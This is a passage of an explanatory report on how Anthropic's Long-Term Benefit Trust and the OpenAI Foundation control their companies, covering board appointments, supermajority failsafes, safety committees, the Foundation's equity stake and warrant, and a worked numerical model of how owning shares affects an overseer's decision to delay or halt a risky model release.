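The nominating committee's membership matters for the same reason. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven co-founders, on the committee. The Trust's voting power therefore legally allows a major shareholder to sit on the committee that can refuse the Trust's candidate.

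There is a reasonable case for letting employees vote on directors. The OpenAI dismissal showed that a board can't do much if nearly all the staff are ready to leave. Anthropic's employees would probably find it harder to walk out over a director they had approved, and a trustee might prefer to learn of their opposition from a vote than from a mass resignation. Employees also know more about the models than almost anyone else. But the vote also gives people with a financial interest in the company's growth a say over who supervises it.

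### Replacing a director to delay a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready for release in six weeks. Tests suggest that it might help an amateur make a biological weapon, though the results are mixed. The three directors elected through the founders' share want to go ahead. Three of the Trust's directors want three more months of testing first. The director in the designated seat sides with the founders' group, so the board favours release by four to three.

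The trustees decide to replace that director with a biosecurity expert who would vote for the delay. With four trustees in office, three would probably have to agree. None of them owns equity, so none would lose money on Anthropic shares if the delay hurt the company.

The candidate then goes to the nominating committee, the first stage that involves people with a financial stake in the company. One member, Daniela Amodei, has 240 million shares, which would lose about $1 billion on paper if markets expected the delay to reduce the company's value by 5%. She might support the expert anyway, since she helped found a company around AI safety and has pledged most of her shares to charity. But an auditor who owned even one share in a client would have to step aside.

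If the committee accepts the expert, the Trust can seat them, and the board then favours delay by four votes to three. If the committee refuses, the employees vote. An engineer who owns 20,000 shares has about $1.7 million in Anthropic stock at the offer price, and a 5% fall would cost them $83,000. Most people would notice that loss, though some would accept it to avoid a catastrophe. Employees may also want the release for reasons unrelated to their shares, such as having worked on the model for a year.

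A vote for the expert would give the Trust its majority despite the committee's objection. If the employees voted against the expert, the trustees would presumably have to propose someone else, and each round would use up some of the six weeks.

If the trustees removed the opposing director before a successor was in place, the board could split three to three. Under the charter that applied in September 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would then break the tie. If that rule still applied after the listing, the trustees would do better to keep the old director until the new one had approval.

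If the director who favoured release held one of the Trust's three other seats, the Trust could choose a replacement without going to the committee or the employees. It could also persuade a founder-elected director. The extra approval blocks the Trust only when it needs all four of its seats to get its way, which is most likely when the founders are united against it.

Even if a majority of directors wanted to delay a release, they might not be able to stop it immediately. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. A board can usually overrule or dismiss its chief executive, so four determined directors should eventually prevail. But they would first need to know that a decision was coming, and the company could release the model before a dispute over who had authority to stop it was resolved.

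### Who could change or abolish the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree on most changes to the Trust. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities were to rise as the Trust gained board seats. Anthropic did not give the percentages in its announcement.

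The failsafe, which lets a supermajority of investors end the arrangement, still appeared to exist shortly before the listing. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard Law paper in which Fried and Reiter identified this power as a key difference from OpenAI's structure.

The company's charter apparently did not include a power to override the Trust. In the September 2026 version that loops examined, Class T stock could be converted into common stock only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes. Any such power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, the private contract that governs the Trust. That agreement was not public in early October, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might limit how the Trust votes. The Trust had no duty to publish either document, although loops thought the listing might lead to their publication.

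The October filing included a full chapter on governance, going further than Anthropic's earlier announcements. It also covered what would happen if the Class T stock passed to someone not committed to the mission. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions in that case. Anthropic said it aimed to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

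*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes more bluntly from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They can clearly block its choice for the designated seat. If the committee refused the Trust's candidate and a hostile employee vote followed, the candidate would be kept out, leaving the Trust with only three directors against the founders' three. A power to rewrite the Trust would be much more serious, because the trustees could then lose the other three seats as well.

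How hard it would be to meet a supermajority requirement depends on whether the trust agreement counts general votes or shares owned. If it counts general votes, the founders' 50.1% lets them veto any attempt to abolish the Trust and gives them much of the vote they would need to abolish it themselves. If it counts shares owned, Amazon and Google's combined 28% is enough to block any change that needs more than 72%, and is a good part of what a coalition would need to abolish the Trust. An outsider who doesn't know which rule applies, or what the threshold is, can't tell how secure the Trust is.

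The balance will shift again as the founders leave. When the Class F share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, since a buyer cannot replace all the directors in one election. The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until the Class F share disappears, and the Trust to run it after that.

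### The board's safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee does some of the detailed work. At the time of the October filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Hastings was the lead independent director.

The Trust appointed Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience seems relevant because drug companies routinely spend years testing products before they can sell them. By a process of elimination, loops inferred that the Trust had also elected Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House.

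It makes sense to bring bad news about a model to a committee without founders or managers. But its two directors can't outvote the other five, and neither has a background in AI research, so they must rely on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to interpret the tests. Stokel-Walker points out that OpenAI's counterpart, the Safety and Security Committee, has explicit authority to halt a release. Frazier's comment suggests that Anthropic's prospectus does not give the company's board an equally clear right to decide on releases.

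### Is the Trust powerless?

Soon after Anthropic announced the Trust, critics pointed out that the company had not published the Trust's terms and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. They argued that Anthropic had never demonstrated that the Trust could do something the stockholders opposed.

As of late 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has some power over Anthropic. The company's charter gives it the right to elect directors, it has used that right several times, and Anthropic had to tell investors about the right before selling them shares. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside shareholders, own stock that gives them no vote on general matters, which limits their influence over the board. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would require agreement from several parties.

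The third complaint has held up better. The appointments of Hastings and Narasimhan do not show that the Trust can prevail against the founders, because there is no sign that the founders objected to either. Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed Narasimhan, as well as Bernanke and Stubbs when they became trustees. Harder tests of the Trust would be a director whom managers didn't want, or a delay that cost a lot of money.

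Mowshowitz also criticises the Trust for looking like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. His criticism fits the membership, since the original five trustees included Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center to study how to make AI systems safe, but none of the current four built a career in that field. The listing document still lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Sensible, public-spirited people without that background could supervise Anthropic's finances and succession plans well and still fail to recognise when a model was too dangerous to release.

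An individual trustee may not need technical expertise in AI. Trustees don't evaluate models. They have to pick good directors and recognise when managers are misleading them, and Bernanke's experience of a financial crisis may be more useful for that than a technical paper on AI. The case for expertise is stronger for the group as a whole, because someone has to judge whether the directors understood the safety evidence, and the trustees are the only people in the structure whom Anthropic requires to have no equity.

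Anthropic's defence is that it never claimed the design was finished. In 2023 it called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example to others. It said the Trust had to resist attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but that nobody was likely to get such an unusual structure right the first time. A failsafe lets the company fix flaws that no one foresaw, including a group of trustees who become incompetent or pursue their own agenda. According to Fortune, Fried and Reiter also considered Anthropic's the better model, though they did not think it had resolved the tension between mission and profit.

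The argument for flexibility was strongest when the Trust was new and had few powers, because the company could learn from mistakes while they did less harm. Anthropic planned for the required supermajorities to rise over time for this reason. But shareholders would have the greatest incentive to use the failsafe just after the trustees had blocked something very profitable, and it might then be hard to tell whether the Trust had malfunctioned or was working as intended.

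Publishing the full trust agreement, including its amendment thresholds, would let outsiders judge how easily that could happen. The trustees could answer the complaint about expertise by filling their fifth seat with a specialist in AI safety, which they can do without the approval of the founders or the employees.

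## How the OpenAI Foundation holds both shares and control

The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI Group and owns a large part of the company, whereas the trustees who oversee Anthropic have no financial stake in it. The Foundation has held both shares and control since October 28, 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring that it had first planned very differently.

### How OpenAI arrived at this structure

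In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from its business. The company would run itself as a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would hire staff and fund work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

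OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization, because both supervise charities and the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the advisory firm Moelis to examine the finances, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, after discussions with Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. That September the nonprofit's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

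The table compares the old structure, the first proposal and the final deal, using Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints all directors and has approval rights over safety decisions |
| Place of the mission | Above profit | At best, one factor beside profit | Above profit in safety decisions, one factor beside it elsewhere |
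| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, by a 2023 report, plus all profits above investors' caps | Equity of about $30 billion, by press reports | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The Foundation kept more power than OpenAI first intended, but less than it had before. Under the old structure, only the nonprofit was to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel has verified.

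### What the stake is worth now

When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's $130 billion stake implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (OpenAI, 2026). Issuing new shares reduces the percentage owned by any shareholder who doesn't buy some. If the Foundation bought none, and nothing else changed the share count, its stake fell to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. This is an estimate, because OpenAI's public description gives the percentage as of October 2025.

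The warrant could add to the Foundation's stake. OpenAI says the Foundation will get more shares the further the share price is above the tenfold target when the warrant expires after 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation would make the company worth $5 trillion, assuming it issues no new shares. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation could get.

Even the timing is a little unclear. Not For Private Gain describes the condition as a tenfold rise *within* 15 years, while OpenAI's explanation suggests that only the price at expiry counts. If the price reached twelve times its starting level in 2032 but fell back to eight times by 2040, the Foundation might qualify under the first reading but would get nothing under the second.

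A stock market listing would dilute the Foundation's stake further if OpenAI sold new shares to the public. It would also make it easier for the Foundation to turn its shares into cash, since most of its wealth exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had made no final decision on timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). The following month, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the listing could happen as soon as 2027.

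### Control comes from a separate class of stock

The size of the stake does not determine who appoints the board. That power comes from Class N common stock, a special class that only the Foundation holds. (It has nothing in common with Anthropic's Class N stock except the letter.)

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) provides that the Foundation will control the company for as long as it holds Class N stock. The agreement sets no minimum for the Foundation's ordinary shares. The Foundation could therefore sell or give away all of them, keep the Class N stock and still appoint every director. It would then resemble Anthropic's Trust, except that the Foundation could fill every board seat.

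Under the agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock. If it did so and kept the ordinary shares, the Foundation would be an extremely rich charity with little say over the company.

While the Foundation holds the Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to change the company's stated mission, sell the company or its main assets, or issue more Class N stock. With some exceptions, the company also needs approval to create other shares that can vote in director elections. A stock market listing would not remove these rights, so the Foundation could own a much smaller percentage of a public company and still choose its whole board.

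The ordinary shares give the Foundation some extra protection. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, removing a director against its wishes would take about 90% of the other votes. That would fall to about 86% if the Foundation held 22%, and to 67% if it sold all its shares.

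This shareholder power is limited because the Foundation would choose the replacements. If investors removed three of nine directors for delaying a profitable model, the Foundation could appoint replacements who would also delay it. Still, a director who wants to keep the job has some reason to care what large investors think. If the Foundation sold its shares to end a conflict of interest, those investors could remove its directors somewhat more easily.

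### What the attorneys general required for safety decisions

OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest". The rule also covers every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

Suppose a three-month delay to a model would cost $4 billion in revenue. A director is not allowed to vote against the delay to spare shareholders that loss. But the director could argue that the revenue would pay for research that serves the mission, or that a less careful competitor would take the lead. A court would find it hard to tell whether the director believed this or was thinking about the share price.

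It may also be unclear which decisions the rule covers. Releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon is plainly a safety issue, but lobbying against a safety law might not be. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the attorneys general did not explicitly include such lobbying. How much computing power to give safety researchers also seems borderline.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and the attorneys general required it to stay there. Its main powers under the California agreement are:

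- to oversee and review how OpenAI handles safety and security in developing and deploying models;
- to approve or refuse the company's actions relating to safety and security, under a contract between the company and the Foundation;
- to require safeguards, up to and including a halt to a model's release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would otherwise allow it.

The last power matters because a company's own thresholds can be too lenient, or can miss a danger that nobody expected when the company wrote them. The committee can use this power without showing that the company broke a rule and without dismissing anyone. In November 2023, by contrast, the directors removed a popular chief executive and then had to defend that decision to the staff.

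Anthropic's trustees have no equivalent power and can act only through the directors they choose. On paper, the OpenAI Foundation, with its very large financial stake, therefore has more direct power over safety than the trustees do.

The limits of that power are harder to judge. The agreement explicitly mentions halting a release, but not halting a training run or the use of a model inside the company. The committee's right of approval may be broad enough to cover both. The answer depends largely on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and on the contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI had not published the resolution when Not For Private Gain examined the deal. It promised to give the contract to California's attorney general, but not to the public.

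The committee also needs people who can examine the evidence. Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors can supervise a company with thousands of employees unless they have full-time staff and outside experts. The Foundation can ask OpenAI Group for research, models and employees free of charge, and its board decides if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs. This right is generous, but any employees the Foundation borrowed would be helping to check their own employer.

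### The promise of a second separate director

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since before the restructuring. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings as a non-voting observer, and the company must give him the same information it gives its directors.

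OpenAI also promised that by October 28, 2026, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, to its board and to the committee. He is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, so the Foundation had its second such director before the deadline.

Christiano's appointment may not satisfy every version of the promise. It meets Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board. California's agreement requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", in addition to the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI's own description has a second director "transition" to that role. Both suggest that someone already on the board in October 2025 would give up a seat at the company,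 and there is no sign that anyone did.

California could reasonably accept the appointment anyway. "Current" might mean current at the end of the year rather than on the date of the agreement. The purpose was presumably to have another director with no duties to the company, and a newcomer may serve that purpose better than someone who has just spent a year on the company's board. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise.

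Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, numbers he called subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he named slowing development as one step developers could take.

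### Nine people on both boards

In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. There would have been one fewer in common if California had insisted on moving an existing director. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. With no known departures, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both boards, and they make up the company's entire board.

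Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of the nine people who govern the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that is supposed to hold his company to its mission. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) identifies this overlap as one of the main concerns about the Foundation's independence.

The committee is more separate from the company than the Foundation's board as a whole is. In June 2026 its members included Kolter, Adam D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone. D'Angelo and Nakasone also vote on the company's board. If those three are still the only members besides Christiano, half the committee votes on both boards, and Kolter and Christiano would need at least one of the other two to form a majority.

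If the committee refused to approve a model and the company's managers released it anyway, the Foundation could try to enforce its contract with the company or replace the company's directors for failing to stop the release. But nine of the eleven people making that decision would be judging their own conduct. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, could object but couldn't outvote them.

The nine could also weaken the committee before a dispute arose. The agreement requires the Foundation to tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but not to get the attorney general's consent. It also doesn't protect individual members, so the Foundation's board could presumably remove someone who refused too many releases, though the attorneys general would probably ask why.

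OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the business advancing together. This argument has some merit. In 2023 the directors complained that managers told them too little, and people who sit on the company's board should hear about its plans early. Two boards with different members might also spend months arguing about ordinary business decisions. However, Kolter's role as an observer shows that a Foundation director can get the information without having a vote at the company.

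Not For Private Gain focuses on the directors' dual loyalties. The same people owe duties to the Foundation and its public beneficiaries and separate duties to the company, and they must always know which role they are in, which even conscientious directors would find difficult. If they became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to appoint the board would mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit partly to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

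The attorneys general responded to the problem by requiring annual training for directors who serve on both boards. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer teach them the duties they owe in each role. Training may help a director who is confused about a duty, but it would do little for one who understands it and is reluctant to vote against a decision he or she recently made at the company.

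The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a slight overstatement, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023. But the dismissal was reversed, and most of the current directors joined after he returned.

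### Who can enforce the terms

Because the Foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act for members of the public, who cannot sue OpenAI Group's directors themselves. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Either attorney general could go to court if the Foundation's directors broke their duties, for example by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

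California can also enforce the agreement in the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's written consent. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. Bonta may hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense.

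This is far more supervision than an ordinary PBC receives, but it has gaps. The agreement doesn't set a penalty for breaking its terms. Meetings every few months and notice of legal changes might not alert either office to a model release planned for the following week. Neither attorney general mainly regulates AI, and their successors may be less interested.

Bonta and Jennings would also have to prove what the directors were thinking. Not For Private Gain suggests that they require the committee to record its reasons for every important decision, so that they can check whether it considered only the mission. This would help even if nobody sued, because the committee would have to give a reason for approving a model.

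### The argument over the price

OpenAI defends the stake mostly as a source of money for charity. When it announced the deal, it said that the more the company succeeds, the more the stake will be worth and the more the Foundation can give away. The Foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against AI's risks. Anthropic's Trust gets no money from Anthropic's success, so it cannot fund anything on that scale.

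The Foundation has only just begun spending. By June 2026 it had announced $50 million in grants from its fund for community organisations, and Taylor had spoken of $1 billion across all its programmes that year. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director and finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, including biosecurity and model safety. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation may be reluctant to pay for safety research that finds expensive problems in OpenAI's own models.

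Critics also argue about what the nonprofit gave up in return, chiefly its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject the plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. California's decision not to object also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

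An invented example shows why the two sides can disagree so widely. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $10 billion from its old 2% stake, compared with $130 billion from a 26% stake. But if OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion under the old terms, compared with $1.3 trillion under the new ones, less any dilution, plus the eventual value of the warrant.

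So the Foundation probably did well from the deal if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but badly if AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, unless the warrant makes up the difference. OpenAI had not fully disclosed the caps or the warrant when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal, so the group did not give a final verdict on the price. But it concluded that the public had lost out unless the stake and warrant together came close to the expected value of the old claim.

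The exchange also affected when the Foundation makes money. Most of its old claim would have paid out only if profits became enormous, so a modest fall in OpenAI's value might have made little difference to the Foundation. Its shares now gain or lose value whenever OpenAI does.

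## How a stake changes the decision to delay or halt a model

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI loses value whenever a safety decision lowers the company's value, whereas the trustees who oversee Anthropic lose no money if Anthropic's value falls. Whether such a loss changes an overseer's decision depends on the size of the loss and on how much the overseer cares about people outside the company. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact.

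### An overseer's choice in numbers

Suppose an overseer owns a share *s* of a company and must approve or refuse the release of a new AI system. The overseer also puts a weight *w* on each dollar of harm to outsiders. Someone with a *w* of 0.2 would give up 20 cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm, and someone with a *w* of zero would give up nothing. The overseer approves the release if:

*s* × the company's expected gain > *w* × the expected harm to outsiders

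Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, and the release has a 98% chance of adding $50 billion to that value and a 2% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the company and does $5 trillion of harm to everyone else. The company's expected gain is 98% of $50 billion minus 2% of $500 billion, or $39 billion. Outsiders' expected loss is 2% of $5 trillion, or $100 billion. If everyone's dollars count equally, the release has a net expected loss of $61 billion.

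An overseer with 26% of the company, the Foundation's share in October 2025, expects to gain about $10 billion from the release and approves it unless *w* is above about 0.10. An overseer with no stake expects to gain nothing, so it refuses if it cares about outsiders even slightly (any positive *w*).

Owning shares doesn't have to lead to a bad decision. If *w* equals *s*, the overseer discounts the company's gains and the outsiders' losses by the same factor, and so approves exactly the releases that do more good than harm. A 26% owner with a *w* of 0.26 would refuse this one. The danger comes from owners who care less about a dollar of harm to a stranger than about their share of a dollar the company gains.

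Most directors own far less than 26%. Armour, Gordon and Min, in *Directors' Rewards*, cite a calculation by David Yermack that directors of Fortune 500 companies in the late 1990s gained 11 cents for every $1,000 added to their company's market value. At that rate, a director would expect to make about $4.3 million from the release. In the formula, very little concern for outsiders (a *w* of 0.00004) would outweigh that gain, but people often value their own money thousands of times more than a stranger's.

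### Why the company's loss stops at $500 billion

The disaster does $5 trillion of harm, but the shareholders together lose only $500 billion because of limited liability, which means they can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. Victims could sue the company for everything it owned. It would then go bankrupt, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

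If the owners had to compensate the victims in full, the company's expected gain of $39 billion would become an expected loss of $61 billion. The 26% owner would expect to lose about $16 billion, and would refuse the release even if they cared about no one else.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to compensate the people it harms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that such a company has too little at stake to be careful enough, and notes that studies of environmental damage provide strong evidence of this effect. Compulsory insurance can help, because a company that takes more care may pay lower premiums. But Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial coverage, which is less than 0.5% of the harm in this example.

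Trout doubts that the AI industry's main problem is being judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks the race for market share matters at least as much. The objection is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, which the largest technology companies could pay for, but none of them could pay for a $5 trillion one.

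Even a solvent company might not have to pay for all the harm it causes. Armour and Gordon, in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, point out that courts mostly award damages for direct physical harm, and that victims generally cannot recover purely financial losses. They were writing about banks, but if a faulty AI system shut down payment networks for a week, much of the damage would also be lost business.

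The table shows how the decision changes with the chance of disaster. The other numbers stay the same.

| Chance of disaster | Company's expected gain | Outsiders' expected loss | Shareholder who ignores outsiders | Overseer with no stake who cares about outsiders | Best decision overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $47 billion | $25 billion | Approves | Refuses | Approve |
| 2% | $39 billion | $100 billion | Approves | Refuses | Refuse |
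| 10% | −$5 billion | $500 billion | Refuses | Refuses | Refuse |

A shareholder who ignores outsiders approves the release until the chance of disaster reaches about 9%. If the effects on everyone are counted, the release stops being worthwhile at about 0.9%. Between those two figures, a stake inclines an overseer to approve a release that isn't worthwhile. The 9% figure would stay the same even if the disaster did $50 trillion of harm, because this shareholder has nothing more to lose once the company is gone.

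Competition makes the gap harder to close. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates the liability that would remove a developer's incentive to release too early in a winner-takes-all race. It would be twice the loss from the catastrophe, which would be $10 trillion here, and the paper acknowledges that developers probably couldn't afford it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, suggests regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules as ways to make developers bear costs that now fall on others.

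### Owners with money elsewhere

Some shareholders would lose money in the disaster through their other investments. An index fund might own 5% of the AI company and 5% of every other company. If half of the $5 trillion of harm falls on those other companies, the fund expects to gain $1.95 billion on its AI shares but lose $2.5 billion on the rest, so it should oppose the release out of self-interest alone.

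Armour and Gordon argue that when a large bank's collapse would damage the whole economy, its diversified shareholders should not want managers to maximise that one bank's share price.

Unlike an index fund, the OpenAI Foundation holds nearly all its wealth in one company. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). So harm to other companies would barely affect its wealth.

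The Foundation is a patient owner, but patience only corrects a focus on short-term results. Bebchuk (2009) argued that bank executives' protection from losses that fell on other people was a separate problem, and would remain even if their pay matched the returns of long-term shareholders. An owner who plans to hold shares for 30 years will care about a scandal that hurts sales in year 10, but still bears none of the harm beyond the company's own value.

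### What a delay costs

An overseer can also ask for more time instead of refusing outright. If a three-month delay costs the company 3% of its value, or $15 billion, the 26% owner loses $3.9 billion.

Whether the owner accepts this cost depends on what the extra time achieves. If further testing removes the danger completely, the company is certain to make $50 billion from the later release, or $35 billion after subtracting the $15 billion cost of waiting. That is only $4 billion less than it expected from releasing immediately. The 26% owner gives up about $1 billion to spare outsiders $100 billion of expected harm. It therefore accepts the delay if *w*, its concern for others, is above about 0.01, a tenth of the level it would need to cancel the release.

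If testing only halves the chance of disaster, the owner needs a *w* of about 0.05. If testing achieves nothing, the owner loses $3.9 billion for no benefit. Nobody knows beforehand which will happen, so an owner who wants to release can truthfully say that waiting has a certain cost but an uncertain benefit.

Withdrawing a model that customers already use may be harder still. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) warns that developers have reasons not to restrict access to a released model, including harm to the company. They may therefore set too high a threshold for acting, or fail to build the systems needed to act quickly. An overseer with a stake is reluctant too, because losing customers lowers the value of its shares.

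### Why the warrant rewards risk more than shares do

Because of limited liability, a share can't be worth less than zero. The Foundation's warrant reaches zero at a much higher company value. If OpenAI issues no new shares, the warrant pays nothing unless the company is worth more than $5 trillion when it expires. The Foundation would therefore get the same from the warrant if the company were worth $4.9 trillion as if it had gone bankrupt.

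Suppose the warrant pays 10% of any value above $5 trillion (an invented figure) and the company can choose between two plans. The careful plan is certain to make it worth $4 trillion. The risky plan has a 40% chance of making it worth $9 trillion and a 60% chance of leaving it worthless, for an average of $3.6 trillion.

| | Careful plan | Risky plan, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26% of the shares | $1,040 billion | $936 billion |
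| Warrant | $0 | $160 billion |
| Total | $1,040 billion | $1,096 billion |

If the owner holds only shares, the careful plan is worth $104 billion more to them than the risky one. Once they also hold the warrant, the risky plan is worth $56 billion more to them, even though under that plan the company is worth less on average and has a 60% chance of collapse.

Armour and colleagues describe a similar "upside bias" in directors who receive options. The bias was small in 2016 because options made up only 3% of the average director's pay at large US companies. The warrant is a bigger part of the Foundation's wealth. The tax filing valued these rights to shares at $26.8 billion, about 16% of the total, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also reports. The ordinary shares were worth five times as much, so they probably still matter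 more to the Foundation.

The warrant could have more influence later. If OpenAI were somewhat below the target with a year to go, a safe strategy would leave the warrant worthless, while a gamble might give it value. If OpenAI were far above the target, the warrant would behave much like ordinary shares, and the Foundation would have a lot to lose from a disaster.

### The case for giving an overseer a stake

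The formula assumes that the overseer already knows the odds. To learn them, the overseer has to read the test results and ask managers awkward questions, and one who gains nothing from the company may not bother. Elson (1997), in *Director Compensation and the Management-Captured Board*, argued that American boards had failed in this way. Managers picked the directors, who received generous cash fees and owned few shares, and so had little reason to challenge the managers. One of Elson's examples was General Motors, whose share of the US car market fell from 52% to 35% before the board dismissed the chief executive. Elson wanted companies to pay outside directors mainly in shares that they couldn't sell while in office, so that they would examine managers' plans as an owner would.

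This is a serious argument, because an overseer can't act on a 2% chance of disaster that it never learns about. However, a stake mostly rewards an overseer for finding problems that would hurt the company. In the example, a shareholder that ignores outsiders has good reason to find out whether the chance of disaster is above 9%. It has no financial reason to find out whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%, since it would approve the release either way, but the public needs to know which it is.

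Armour and colleagues raise a similar concern about how boards oversee legal compliance. They accept that directors on fixed pay have weak incentives to engage with oversight, but worry that directors paid in shares will focus on raising the share price in the short term and become "cheerleaders" for managers.

An overseer with no stake may also refuse too often. At a 0.5% chance of disaster, the release is worth $22 billion more than its expected harm, but the overseer in the table still refuses because it gives no weight to the company's profit. People would probably blame the overseer for a disaster, but few would notice the benefits lost to a needless refusal.

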